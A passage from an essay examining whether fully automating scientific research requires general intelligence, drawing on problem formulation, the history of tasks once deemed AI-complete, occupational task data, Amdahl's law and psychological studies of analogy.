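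They do think narrow versions might be enough for most investigations, at least for now, because most stay within one field. If a project needed a more creative and general approach, they would use distillation, which means training one system to imitate another. The narrow system would gain some of the general system's ability to handle new cases but would know only about the relevant fields. This is close to the test of removing a model's other abilities. If the distilled system did research in its field as well as the general one, that research would not need general intelligence, even though engineers had used general intelligence to build the system.

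Bengio's team has continued to develop the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. As a design principle, LawZero holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. If this is right, a system could understand all current scientific knowledge and still not be an AGI under definitions that include motives, such as Bennett's. But Scientist AI would take its questions from people, who have preferences, so it would not show that science can be done without preferences.

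### Solving a problem and posing one

Drexler and Bengio both leave people the job of deciding what to work on, at least at first. Battleday and Gershman, who study cognition at Harvard, think this job is what makes science hard to automate. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist has already specified what goes into a calculation, what should come out and how to score the result. The work may still take years, but everyone knows from the start what would count as success. The hard problem is writing that specification.

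They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems". Einstein's advantage was that he was answering a better question, not that he had a better method for finding answers. They think the hard problem also arises outside scientific revolutions. A first-year graduate student looking for something to work on faces it, because there is no catalogue of well-specified problems.

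Their reply to Simon is that his programs solved problems which people had already posed. One of their examples is STAHLp, a program by Donald Rose and Simon's collaborator Pat Langley that reproduces the discovery of oxygen. It starts with two beliefs from the eighteenth century:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury, a powder that we now call mercury oxide, and phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed metals gave off when heated.
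- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Together these beliefs imply that the calx contains itself. STAHLp searches for the correction that affects the fewest other beliefs, and adds the gas to the mercury in the first belief. The revised belief is that the gas combines with the metal when the calx forms, as oxygen does.

But the programmers had picked those two beliefs out of a mass of observations, many of them inconsistent, and had given STAHLp a notation in which a gas could be an ingredient. Most chemists in continental Europe at the time did not think air took part in chemical combinations. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had to change what chemistry was about, and start keeping track of the air that others had ignored, before anyone could state the problem that STAHLp solves. Simon explains how to search a space of possibilities, but the difficult part in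 this case was creating a space that included oxygen.

Battleday and Gershman divide the hard problem into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding which constraints existing knowledge places on the theory. Scientists usually revise these decisions while working on the solution. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, for example, began with magnetism, which he pictured as whirling vortices in a medium. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he added small wheels between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The wheels turned out to be a good model of electric current, so he widened the problem to include electricity, and eventually light.

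Maxwell's way of working is a more serious difficulty for Drexler than the cost of training models. Someone has to define a task before a service can perform it. If attempts to solve a problem keep changing the problem, the service that poses problems and the service that solves them are not loosely coupled.

Even tightly coupled jobs can belong to different workers, though. A supervisor and a student may revise a problem together every week, with the supervisor judging what is worth asking and the student doing most of the work. People and machines can also divide the work, as with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had wanted to know how a protein folds, step by step, but the system's designers settled for predicting the final shape. This let them use a huge amount of data on protein sequences that contains little information about the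 process of folding. As a result, AlphaFold2 is less reliable on questions that depend on the process, such as what a new mutation will do. The designers posed the new problem and the machine solved it, but they could choose it well only because they knew what machines could do with that kind of data, so posing a problem well apparently requires understanding a good deal about how to solve it.

### Whether posing problems is a bounded skill

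On the bounded-skills view, engineers can automate a task if it has inputs, outputs and some standard of success. Problem formulation has fairly clear inputs and outputs. It starts from the state of a field and produces a set of phenomena to explain, some constraints and a way of scoring answers.

The standard of success is much less clear for choosing a research question. Scientists get no immediate sign that they have picked the right one, and it can take decades to find out. Battleday and Gershman add that a good problem depends partly on taste, usefulness and the scientific community, and that graduate students learn what matters from their advisers. Engineers could train a system to pose problems that score well by some measure, but somebody would have to choose the measure, and that looks like another version of the hard problem of deciding what to study.

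This regress is less damaging than it looks, because human scientists also got their standards from somewhere, mostly from teachers and colleagues, and we still think they can pose problems. Even if people still choose what science is for, most of the hard problem remains, and Battleday and Gershman's own account offers some guidance on it. They say that scientists revise a problem when a theory contradicts itself, when it might explain more than they set out to explain, when no single theory fits all the phenomena, or when new phenomena turn up. A machine could look for all of these signs, and STAHLp already detects some contradictions.

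Simon could fairly call this another search, through a space of problems instead of solutions. But the signs mostly show that something is wrong with the current problem, and are less helpful for choosing a better one from the countless alternatives. Maxwell found his alternative by thinking about machinery, which was not part of the problem he had set himself. If good formulations often come from such distant subjects, a system that poses problems will need very broad knowledge, though it still won't need to be able to build the machines.

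Taste in research problems seems fairly specific to a field. A physicist who knows what to ask in optics may have no idea what to ask in sociology. This suggests that people learn taste field by field, so it could be a bounded skill. Human examples can't show whether it is separable from general intelligence, because every physicist with good taste has both. Only a machine that posed good problems but was bad at most other things would clearly show that it is.

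In 2024, Battleday and Gershman concluded that humans were still the only intelligent systems able to solve the hard problem. They called The AI Scientist "arguably the first artificial scientist that addresses the hard problem", but most of its ideas were small changes, such as adding a component that had worked elsewhere. People had also given it the starting code and the aim of reducing a model's error.

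The division of labour was similar in a theoretical physics result that Anthropic (2026) described in a research round-up. People identified the problem, and a language model found a simpler and more general formula. We would expect this if machines can't pose good problems, but also if the physicists already had a problem they wanted to solve and never asked the model to choose one.

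## The historical record of problems once called AI-complete

Whether research needs a general mind is hard to settle by argument alone. But people have also said that other problems need one, and machines have since solved some of them. If those earlier claims were mistaken, we have some reason to doubt the claim about science.

The best-known candidates come from the Jargon File and Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia article, which Yampolskiy quotes. Both list vision and natural language, and Shapiro adds problem solving, as well as knowledge representation and reasoning (storing facts explicitly and deriving new ones from them). Other writers proposed translation, common-sense planning and choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word.

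We can learn little from Shapiro's additions. He reasoned that every area of AI consists of problems to be solved, so a machine that had mastered "problem solving" would have mastered all of AI. He also thought that representation and reasoning were together sufficient for general intelligence. On either account, any machine that succeeded would have general intelligence, so no result could show that the claim was wrong. We learn more from specific tasks, because a machine could succeed at one and still be incapable of anything else.

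### Chess

Chess is on neither list, and Yampolskiy's definitions exclude it, but people used to make the same kind of claim about it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game, saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." According to Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, this speculation came from the idea that a reasoner must be able to step outside a problem and think about it from a higher level.

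IBM's Deep Blue examined huge numbers of possible continuations, scored the resulting positions with a formula its designers had written by hand, and skipped lines of play that couldn't change its choice. In February 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. It won the rematch in 1997. Davis pointed out that it couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

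By the time of the first match, Hofstadter had changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, and he compared playing chess without deep thought to flying without flapping your wings. Herbert Simon had been more confident in machines, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, but he later admitted he hadn't understood that brute force would matter more than selective search. Both men had assumed that a machine would have to play somewhat like a person.

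Davis partly defended Hofstadter. Kasparov won in 1996 by finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and steering the games toward them, which required him to think about the machine as well as the board. Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this is immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who can't, even if a later machine wins at chess. He may be right about what abstract thought is good for, but the 1997 match refuted Hofstadter's claim about what winning at chess requires.

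Chess engines are now far stronger than any person but can do nothing else. The general-purpose models GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro can discuss poetry and most other subjects, but they play chess well below grandmaster level. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated them at 2071 and 2201 respectively, on a scale where the median grandmaster is at about 2730. By the standard rating formula, Gemini-3.1-Pro would score about 5% of the points against that grandmaster. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that grandmaster-level chess neither requires general ability nor automatically comes with it.

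Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, which joins a chess network to a small language model and plays at a rating of about 2700. Its training included questions such as which pieces can give check, and it can explain its moves in plain English. It learned to write explanations partly from examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, but it has only about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest models. Davis had noticed that chess programs couldn't say anything about chess, and fixing that didn't require general intelligence either.

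### Pronouns and common sense

Common sense looked like a safer candidate for an AI-complete problem. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing Test with short questions about pronouns. One begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Word order doesn't help, since it is the same in both versions, and Levesque and his colleagues tried to choose words whose associations would not give the answer away. A reader apparently has to know how objects fit into containers. Their strongest claim was that anything able to answer a series of such questions was very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people.

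At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions, not much better than chance. In 2019 a language model scored 90% on the standard set of 273, on which people score around 95%. Hofstadter had written to Davis in 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever ways to handle this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

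Davis and Morgenstern came to agree. With Kocijan and colleagues, they concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that it had been a mistake to assume that resolving a pronoun takes common sense. Some of the questions were also flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can guess that "it" is the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. But only 37 of the 273 questions had clues like this. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so the models must have learned a good deal more. They also cite a study by Elazar and others, in which the models' scores fell significantly under stricter training and scoring.

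They found little evidence that language models could use common sense consistently. That finding predates the current models, so it doesn't show how much common sense machines have now. But the model that passed in 2019 was nowhere near AGI, so the proposers' strongest claim was wrong.

### Translation, vision and programming

In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the classic argument that a program could not translate well without help. In his example, a boy has been looking for his toy box, and the next sentence is, "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that this is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could have enough knowledge of this sort.

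In 2018 Microsoft announced that its translation system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. The judges had compared the translations one sentence at a time. Professional translators preferred the human versions when Samuel Läubli and two colleagues showed them whole articles. General-purpose language models now translate long documents, and they correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen."

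Vision followed a similar course. In 2015 neural networks became better than a human volunteer at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, such as breeds of dog, but those networks could do nothing else. The Jargon File's problem was to build a system that sees as well as a person, which would include noticing that an overloaded shelf is about to give way. General-purpose models can now answer questions about almost any photograph. It is hard to say when the problem would count as solved, because nobody has listed everything that people use their eyes for.

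In 2012 Yampolskiy wrote that, outside strictly restricted domains, no program could turn ordinary descriptions, with their unwritten requirements, into working code. Ten years later AlphaCode, a DeepMind system trained on program code and past contest problems, did about as well in programming contests as a mid-ranking human entrant. But contest problems state their requirements explicitly. The systems that now write software from loose descriptions are mostly general-purpose models, which can also translate, discuss photographs and explain jokes. They are not AGI on the ordinary definition, since people are still better at many cognitive tasks, but they are far more general than Deep Blue.

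### Wrong claims or smaller problems

The simplest reading of these cases is that the claims were wrong. Machines managed to play chess and interpret pronouns without general thought, which observers had believed necessary because people use it for these tasks. Kocijan and colleagues warn against inferring how a machine must do a task from how people do it.

The usual reply is that machines solved narrower versions of the problems while the full versions stayed open. This is a good reply for vision and translation, where the early successes were in sorting photographs and translating isolated sentences. It is wrong for chess, because Deep Blue played the whole game, under normal rules, against the best player in the world. The pronoun test was narrow from the start because its designers wanted something easy to mark that could stand in for common sense. They were wrong that it could, but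 their mistake is little evidence about whether common sense requires general intelligence.

For programming, the gap Reed noted between automatic graders and human maintainers on SWE-Bench roughly measures how much the narrowing matters. A grader checks whether the code passes its tests, while a maintainer has to keep working with the code afterwards.

But if people call every version of a problem that a machine solves a narrow one, nothing can count against the claim that the problem is AI-complete. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier raised this with the designers of the pronoun test in 2012, when he asked whether passing the test would alone convince them that a program was intelligent. It was a good question because they had to answer it before they knew which program would pass or how.

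The success of general-purpose models can support either side. Translation, pronouns and programming look like different problems, yet similar models trained on large amounts of text made rapid progress on all of them within a few years. This is a little like Mueller's idea that solving one problem in AI would solve the rest. The Jargon File's doubt that language was as modular as it looked also has some support, since engineers did not master language by building separate modules for grammar, facts and reasoning.

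But the ability these problems shared turned out to be less than AGI. A defender of the bounded-skills view could also argue that a general model may be the cheapest way to automate programming, as Barnett's prices suggest, but not the only way. AlphaCode is some evidence for this, but only for contest problems.

### From these cases to science

The argument from past failures is that people once thought chess, translation and working out what pronouns refer to needed general intelligence, and were wrong, so they are probably wrong about science too. It has some force against the argument that scientists use their whole minds, so a machine would have to match all their abilities, because that pattern of reasoning has a poor record. It has less force against Fodor's argument for the generality view, because Fodor starts from how evidence bears on hypotheses and only then considers what kind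 of system could use that evidence.

The record is a weak basis for predicting what will happen with science. It contains only five cases, and these are closer to three independent cases, because similar methods account for most of the progress on the three language problems. They are also the cases that people remember, partly because the claims about them were definite enough to be proved wrong. Yampolskiy's list of candidates also includes foreign policy and problem solving, but nobody has announced that a machine has solved either, and it isn't clear what such an announcement would mean.

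Science resembles those open-ended problems more than chess. In The Spokesman-Review, the philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial because the players have perfect information, and contrasted it with football and war. Like football players and generals, scientists lack perfect information, and they often don't know which facts are missing. Science also includes several of the other problems, since researchers have to read papers, write code and interpret images. Even if no single part of science requires general intelligence, doing all the parts together, in every field, might.

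A loose trend in the record also favours the generality view. Specialised systems were enough for chess, photographs and separate sentences, but as tasks became more open-ended, the successful systems became more general. If the trend continued, specialised systems would make discoveries within well-defined fields, while covering the whole of science would require something much closer to AGI. But the trend rests on the same few cases, and cost may explain much of it.

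Boutilier's question is a good one for people who think science is AI-complete. Suppose AI systems ran all chemistry research for ten years without help, choosing their own questions, but could not plan a family holiday. Some people would then give up the claim, while others would say that chemistry was only a narrowed version of science and wait to see whether the systems could do sociology.

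## Occupational data on what researchers do

Scientists plan, write, persuade, teach, schedule and repair things, and a machine that could do all of that could apparently do most other jobs as well. It may seem odd, for example, to imagine a system that could run chemistry research for ten years but could not plan a family holiday. Records of what researchers do at work offer a partial test of this argument for the generality view.

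### The tasks of a medical scientist

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks of hundreds of occupations. Erdil and Barnett used its list for medical scientists in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They asked whether a machine could do each task with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Writing reports, coding and proving theorems would all count. The table gives O\*NET's importance score for each task, out of 100, and Erdil and Barnett's answer.

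| Importance | Task | Is abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Following safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, pesticides, parasites and so on | No |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing samples of organs, tissue and cells | No |
| 82 | Standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
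| 78 | Developing methods and instruments, and presenting the findings | No |
| 78 | Teaching doctors, students and technicians | Yes |
| 77 | Studying health and physiological processes | No |
| 75 | Writing journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Writing grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigating the causes and spread of diseases | No |
| 70 | Using equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Working out health and safety standards with officials and companies | Yes |
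| 60 | Advising doctors, teachers and researchers | Yes |

They judged that abstract reasoning is enough for 6 of the 14 tasks, but for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need skilled use of a computer, and those that need a person physically present. They found that much of the work involves handling physical things or acting with considerable independence.

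They conclude that to automate research fully, a system would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, keep complex projects on course for a long time and carry out physical experiments. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

They were arguing against the idea that AI will automate science first because science is mostly reasoning, and their argument against it is good. It gives weaker support to the claim that science requires general intelligence.

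### What the labels can show

Erdil and Barnett describe their labels as guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they count teaching laboratory procedures, but not planning a study, as abstract reasoning. Swapping those two labels would leave the total at six abstract reasoning tasks out of fourteen, but would raise the number in the top five from one to two.

A bigger problem is that a "no" can mean very different things. AGI is about cognitive tasks, so a need for hands doesn't count for or against the necessity claim. At least three of the eight "no" tasks, including two of the top five, are largely manual: following safety procedures, preparing samples and using equipment. GPT-4.5's three groups are better because they separate the need for physical presence from everything else, though a language model's guesses are no more reliable than a person's.

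A "no" shows only that a task takes more than abstract reasoning, even when the task involves no manual work. Recognising diseased tissue under a microscope gets a "no" because it takes vision, but engineers have built image classifiers that do it and can't do anything else.

The choice of occupation matters too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) points out that thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, while experiments make up much of it in drug development and particle physics. A mathematician's task list would presumably get mostly "yes" answers. This doesn't weaken Erdil and Barnett's case against reasoning alone, which needs only one demanding occupation. But the list would support the necessity claim only if it showed that research takes nearly every ability people have.

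O\*NET OnLine's *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists* lists 18 of the 21 cognitive abilities in O\*NET's scheme, leaving out only spatial orientation, visualisation and switching between several activities at once. This doesn't show that a machine would need nearly the full range of human cognitive abilities to do the job, because the scheme defines abilities very broadly. "Problem sensitivity", for instance, is the ability to tell when something is wrong or likely to go wrong. A scientist uses it to notice that a cell culture has gone cloudy, and a parent uses it to notice that a child is too quiet, but a machine could be good at the first and hopeless at the second.

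Job descriptions also record how people work, which may not be necessary to get the same results. In O\*NET's survey, 84% of medical scientists said they had face-to-face discussions every day, and 89% called working in a group extremely important. Scientists work in groups partly because nobody has enough knowledge or time to do everything alone. Machines that shared all their data might not need the meetings. Similarly, the top task on the list, following safety procedures, matters partly because toxic materials can poison scientists.

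Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, mention a case in which relying on human observers hindered research. Researchers who study animals can unconsciously see what they expect to see. When other researchers automated the observation of newborn chicks, they refuted earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns.

### One project from question to paper

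A task list is too coarse to show how much of an ability a job requires, so the example below follows a single project, which is invented but uses real chemistry.

A hospital doctor writes to a microbiologist that ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, has been failing more often since March. The microbiologist first has to find out what the doctor means by "failing", which could be that patients still have a fever or that the laboratory still finds bacteria. A system could have this conversation even if it could discuss only infections and their treatment, as long as it could recognize a vague answer and ask again.

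She then has to judge whether the problem is worth a year of work. Suppose the drug normally fails in 10% of patients, and this spring it failed in 9 out of 40. The probability of at least that many failures by chance is under 2%. But there are hundreds of hospitals, so a few will have a spring like this through bad luck. Deciding whether to go on takes statistics and some sense of which puzzles in microbiology are likely to yield results, but not the kind of judgment people use to choose a school or a friend.

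A researcher suspects that bacteria have become resistant and plans a study. She needs ethical approval before she can collect samples and freezer space before they arrive, and the technician is away in June. This kind of planning has to account for the order, cost and duration of tasks, and for what to do when one runs late. Ordinary scheduling software already does part of it.

The tests then show that the usual dose kills the bacteria. The original question was badly posed, and the new one is why the drug isn't reaching them. To answer it, the microbiologist has to learn how the gut absorbs drugs, which is outside her field. She can learn this from papers and from a pharmacologist down the corridor, so it is a fairly restricted kind of learning. A group of specialised systems might skip this learning by passing the question to the pharmacology system, but some system would first have to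 identify it as a pharmacology question.

Blood tests show low levels of ciprofloxacin, mostly in patients on two wards, and nothing in their records explains it. Then a nurse mentions that those wards have a new orange juice with added calcium at breakfast. Calcium binds to ciprofloxacin in the gut, so less of the drug gets into the blood.

This is the hardest step for the bounded-skills view, because the useful fact came up in a chat about an ordinary morning. A specialised system could still have found it another way. Pharmacologists already know about calcium's effect, so the system could have listed everything that contains calcium and checked the list against the kitchen's orders. If nobody had known about the effect, the system would have had to pick out the juice from everything else that changed in March, such as the cleaning products and the night rota. That would take broad knowledge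 of life in a hospital, but not the ability to run one.

To confirm the explanation, the microbiologist asks half of a new group of patients to take their pills with water. She has to explain the trial to them and notice if someone is agreeing only out of politeness. A machine that could do this well would understand people fairly broadly. Finally, she writes the paper and answers a reviewer who suspects that the patients had kidney trouble, which also requires communication, but in a narrow and rather formulaic style.

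A restricted form of the ability would be enough for most of the project. The exceptions are the juice and the patients' consent, which involve everyday life. A project about marriage would have far more such exceptions, and one about crystals would probably have fewer.

### Using an ability and needing all of it

Research uses planning, but that doesn't mean it needs the full range of planning that people can do. A car's navigation system plans routes well but can't plan a meal, so at least some kinds of planning can exist without the rest.

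A defender of the generality view can reasonably reply that the necessity claim is about all of science. Each project may use only a small part of human planning, while all the projects together use most of it. For example, an anthropologist may have to plan months of living in a village, and an economist may have to organise a lottery that gives money to some families and not to others.

Occupational data can't show how large that total is, because O\*NET uses one name for every kind of planning. A better test would be to list the planning problems that come up in research and see which human planning problems never come up there.

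Experts also disagree about whether skill at research would carry over to other work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research, held by a Georgetown University research centre. It lists some abilities that high levels of automation would probably require. One is handling "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. Another is learning new facts and skills during the work.

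Some participants thought it obvious that an AI with the skills to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others, much like Reed, thought it would fail in other fields until someone put substantial effort into collecting data and adapting the AI to each one.

If the first group is right, Erdil and Barnett's conclusion follows, at least for AI research. But like Barnett's argument about cost, it would be a prediction about the systems engineers are likely to build, and it wouldn't show that research needs the ability to run a shop.

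Another reason to doubt the prediction is that research tolerates failure better than many jobs do. A machine that had one brilliant idea among a hundred bad ones could be a great help to chemistry if testing the bad ones took little time and money, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

### Why "fully" matters

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, and machines do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days of work remain, so the project finishes ten times as fast. In general, automating a share *p* of the work speeds up a project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 for half the work and 100 for 99% of it.

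Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces it to a 1967 paper about parallel processors. The gain is even smaller if the automated part still takes some time. In Blekhman's example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

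The formula has a ceiling unless *p* is exactly 1, and better machines can raise that ceiling only by taking over more of the work. Full and nearly full automation therefore differ greatly in practice, but the formula doesn't show what the remaining work requires. The last 10 days might be spent waiting for bacteria to grow, which takes no intelligence.

A very short step can also be indispensable. Suppose the hospital project took 2,000 hours and the microbiologist spent one of them talking to the nurse. If machines did everything else instantly, the project would be 2,000 times as fast, and most people would call it automated. But if no machine could do that hour's work or find out about the juice another way, the project would end without an answer. So the one step that requires general intelligence could take up a tiny share of the time.

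In discussing *p*, the LessWrong post also says that published estimates of how much work has to stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now. None of them measures the minimum human time the work requires. Task lists have the same weakness.

Jones drops the assumption that the remaining work goes on at its old pace. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and can spend whatever it saves on automated tasks on the others. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks and become infinitely good at everything they do, his ceiling is 225-fold instead of tenfold. Leaving only a tenth of the tasks to humans gives a factor of 10, as before. Spending all the money for human work on that tenth gives another factor of 10. The last factor, 2.25, comes from perfecting the machines laboratories already had, which he assumes took a third of the budget.

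The ceiling is much higher but still finite. If machines take over only 25% of the human tasks, the ceiling falls to fourfold. Jones thinks such limits are realistic because past tools have run into them. He says a large matrix calculation in his field would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

All of these calculations treat the list of tasks as fixed. Toner and colleagues describe one possibility, an "expanding pie", in which human researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that machines can't yet do. In that case, machines could take over every task on today's list without fully automating research.

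### Judgment and other bottlenecks

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect judgment in particular to stay human. In *AI in Science*, they define it as the ability to evaluate the practical and moral significance of how things are or might be. It includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, understanding how people will feel, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They divide research into four stages, which are generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing the designs, and they see a role for human judgment in each.

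In their model, research productivity is the product of the productivities of the four stages. It has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law, because making one stage a thousand times more productive makes research as a whole a thousand times more productive. But if machines can't do one of the stages at all without people, their productivity at that stage is zero, and so is the product, however good they are at the other three.

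One example is a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whom to release before trial. The defendants' faces predicted the decisions, but it wasn't clear which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release, and people who compared them with the originals said the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The people contributed something the algorithm couldn't, but describing the difference between two photographs is a fairly narrow skill.

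Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't claim that machines could never have it. They also hold that a true AGI would need human-level judgment. That is plausible, but the necessity claim depends on the reverse, that nothing short of AGI could have enough judgment for science. Someone with all the abilities in their definition of judgment would be close to generally intelligent, but the microbiologist used only some of them, and only about microbiology, when she decided to continue her project.

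Their own evidence is a reason to be cautious about calling any human advantage lasting. Their typical example of judgment is a set of puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In early 2024, leading models scored no more than about 9%. By January 2026, the best systems scored 54% on a harder version, on which individual people average about 60%.

Musslick and colleagues, who include Ross King, don't single out one missing ability. They describe four bottlenecks:

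- Inputs: choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements, which are hard to collect in a form that machines can use reliably.
- Computation: the number of possible experiments grows too fast for a machine to consider them all.
- Hardware: some experiments need robots that nobody has built, or equipment that works in only one field.
- Goals: some choices, such as which of two models to prefer, are partly a matter of taste, so it is hard to give a machine a clear objective.

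This list fits the bounded-skills view fairly well, because the first three bottlenecks have separate remedies, such as standard data formats, better algorithms and better robots. The last one is harder to fix and overlaps with what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment.

Musslick and colleagues also describe programs that can already pick the most informative experiment from a given set, much as Scientist AI would. In some simulations, though, choosing experiments at random worked better than relying on a theory, because the theory could be wrong. Researchers may therefore use more judgment in choosing experiments than they need. But both methods choose from a range of experiments that people have defined, so in the hospital project neither could have tested the juice until somebody thought of including it.

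## Observations and experiments on how people find analogies

The microbiologist in the hospital project needed a single fact from outside her field, but other discoveries seem to have needed a whole pattern. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) mention the comparisons of blood circulation to a hydraulic system, the atom to a solar system and a gas to colliding billiard balls. These are distant analogies, in which a scientist uses a pattern from one field to solve a problem in a field that looks unrelated. Nobody knows in advance which field will supply the pattern, so a machine that makes such discoveries apparently has to know about all of them. This is Fodor's point about isotropy, applied to patterns instead of single facts.

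The argument conflates three things that a machine could have separately: broad knowledge, skill at mapping one structure onto another, and a wide range of practical abilities. To connect blood with plumbing, a scientist has to know something about both and see that the heart corresponds to a pump and the arteries to pipes. She doesn't need practical abilities such as mending boilers, running shops or teaching children to read, but a machine would need a very wide range of these to count as AGI. Distant analogies therefore support the necessity claim only if broad knowledge or skill at mapping can't exist without that range.

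### How a mapping works

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) set out rules for what people carry over from one subject to another. Her main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system, with the nucleus corresponding to the sun and the electron to a planet. The table shows some of the things people know about the solar system and whether each carries over to the atom.

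| Solar system | Atom | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow. | The nucleus is yellow. | No |
| The sun is hotter than the planet. | The nucleus is hotter than the electron. | No |
| The sun is more massive than the planet. | The nucleus is more massive than the electron. | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet. | The nucleus attracts the electron. | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun. | The electron revolves around the nucleus. | Yes |
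| The attraction causes the revolving. | The attraction causes the revolving. | Yes |

The colour is left out because it describes one object by itself, and an analogy carries over relations between objects. But "hotter than" is a relation too, and it is also left out. Gentner explains this by saying that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The force between the sun and a planet is *Gm*₁*m*₂/*R*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *R* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The electric force in the atom has the same form, with charges in place of the masses. In both cases the lighter object accelerates more, so it moves more. If we made the planet heavier than the sun, the sun would go round the planet, but making the planet hotter than the sun wouldn't change the orbits.

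These rules depend only on the form of the statements, such as how many objects each one relates and how the statements are linked, so the same procedure would work for atoms, armies or plumbing. Mapping could therefore be a bounded skill even though scientists can use it in every field. However, Gentner assumes that both subjects have already been described in matching terms, such as "attracts". Choosing those terms may be the harder part, as it was for the programmers who gave STAHLp a notation in which a gas could be an ingredient. A good mapping can also lead to a false conclusion, such as the idea that electrons travel in planet-like orbits, which physicists gave up in the 1920s.

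### Noticing an analogy and using it

Gick and Holyoak tested whether people could use a distant analogy to solve a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker's earlier studies of problem solving. In the problem, a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, at most about one person in ten thought of it.

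Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator inside has planted mines on them that a large force would set off. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The match isn't perfect, since the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays do the destroying themselves. But when the experimenters told people to try using the story, most found the solution, including 76% in one experiment, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

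Gick and Holyoak then removed the instruction. They had people memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, in what looked like a memory test, before giving them the tumour problem. Of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who were told nothing, and probably only one of those 3 had connected the problem to the fortress story. The two groups remembered that story equally well. When people memorised only the fortress story, 7 of 17 found the solution without a hint, 6 more found it after a hint and 4 never did.

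The hint didn't identify which of the three stories to use or explain how it was relevant. The people who needed the hint already knew the story and could map it onto the problem, but they hadn't noticed that it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak point out that someone with a hint could simply try all three stories. That strategy would be hopeless outside the laboratory, because almost anything a person remembers might contain a useful analogy.

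Later research suggests that people are a little better at noticing analogies. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people could notice an analogous cue without a hint if they came across it after leaving a problem unsolved. In a similar experiment, Gick and Holyoak had interrupted people's work on the tumour problem with the fortress story and found no benefit. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports that people tend to remember earlier cases that share a new case's surface features rather than its structure, but adds that other researchers have disputed this.

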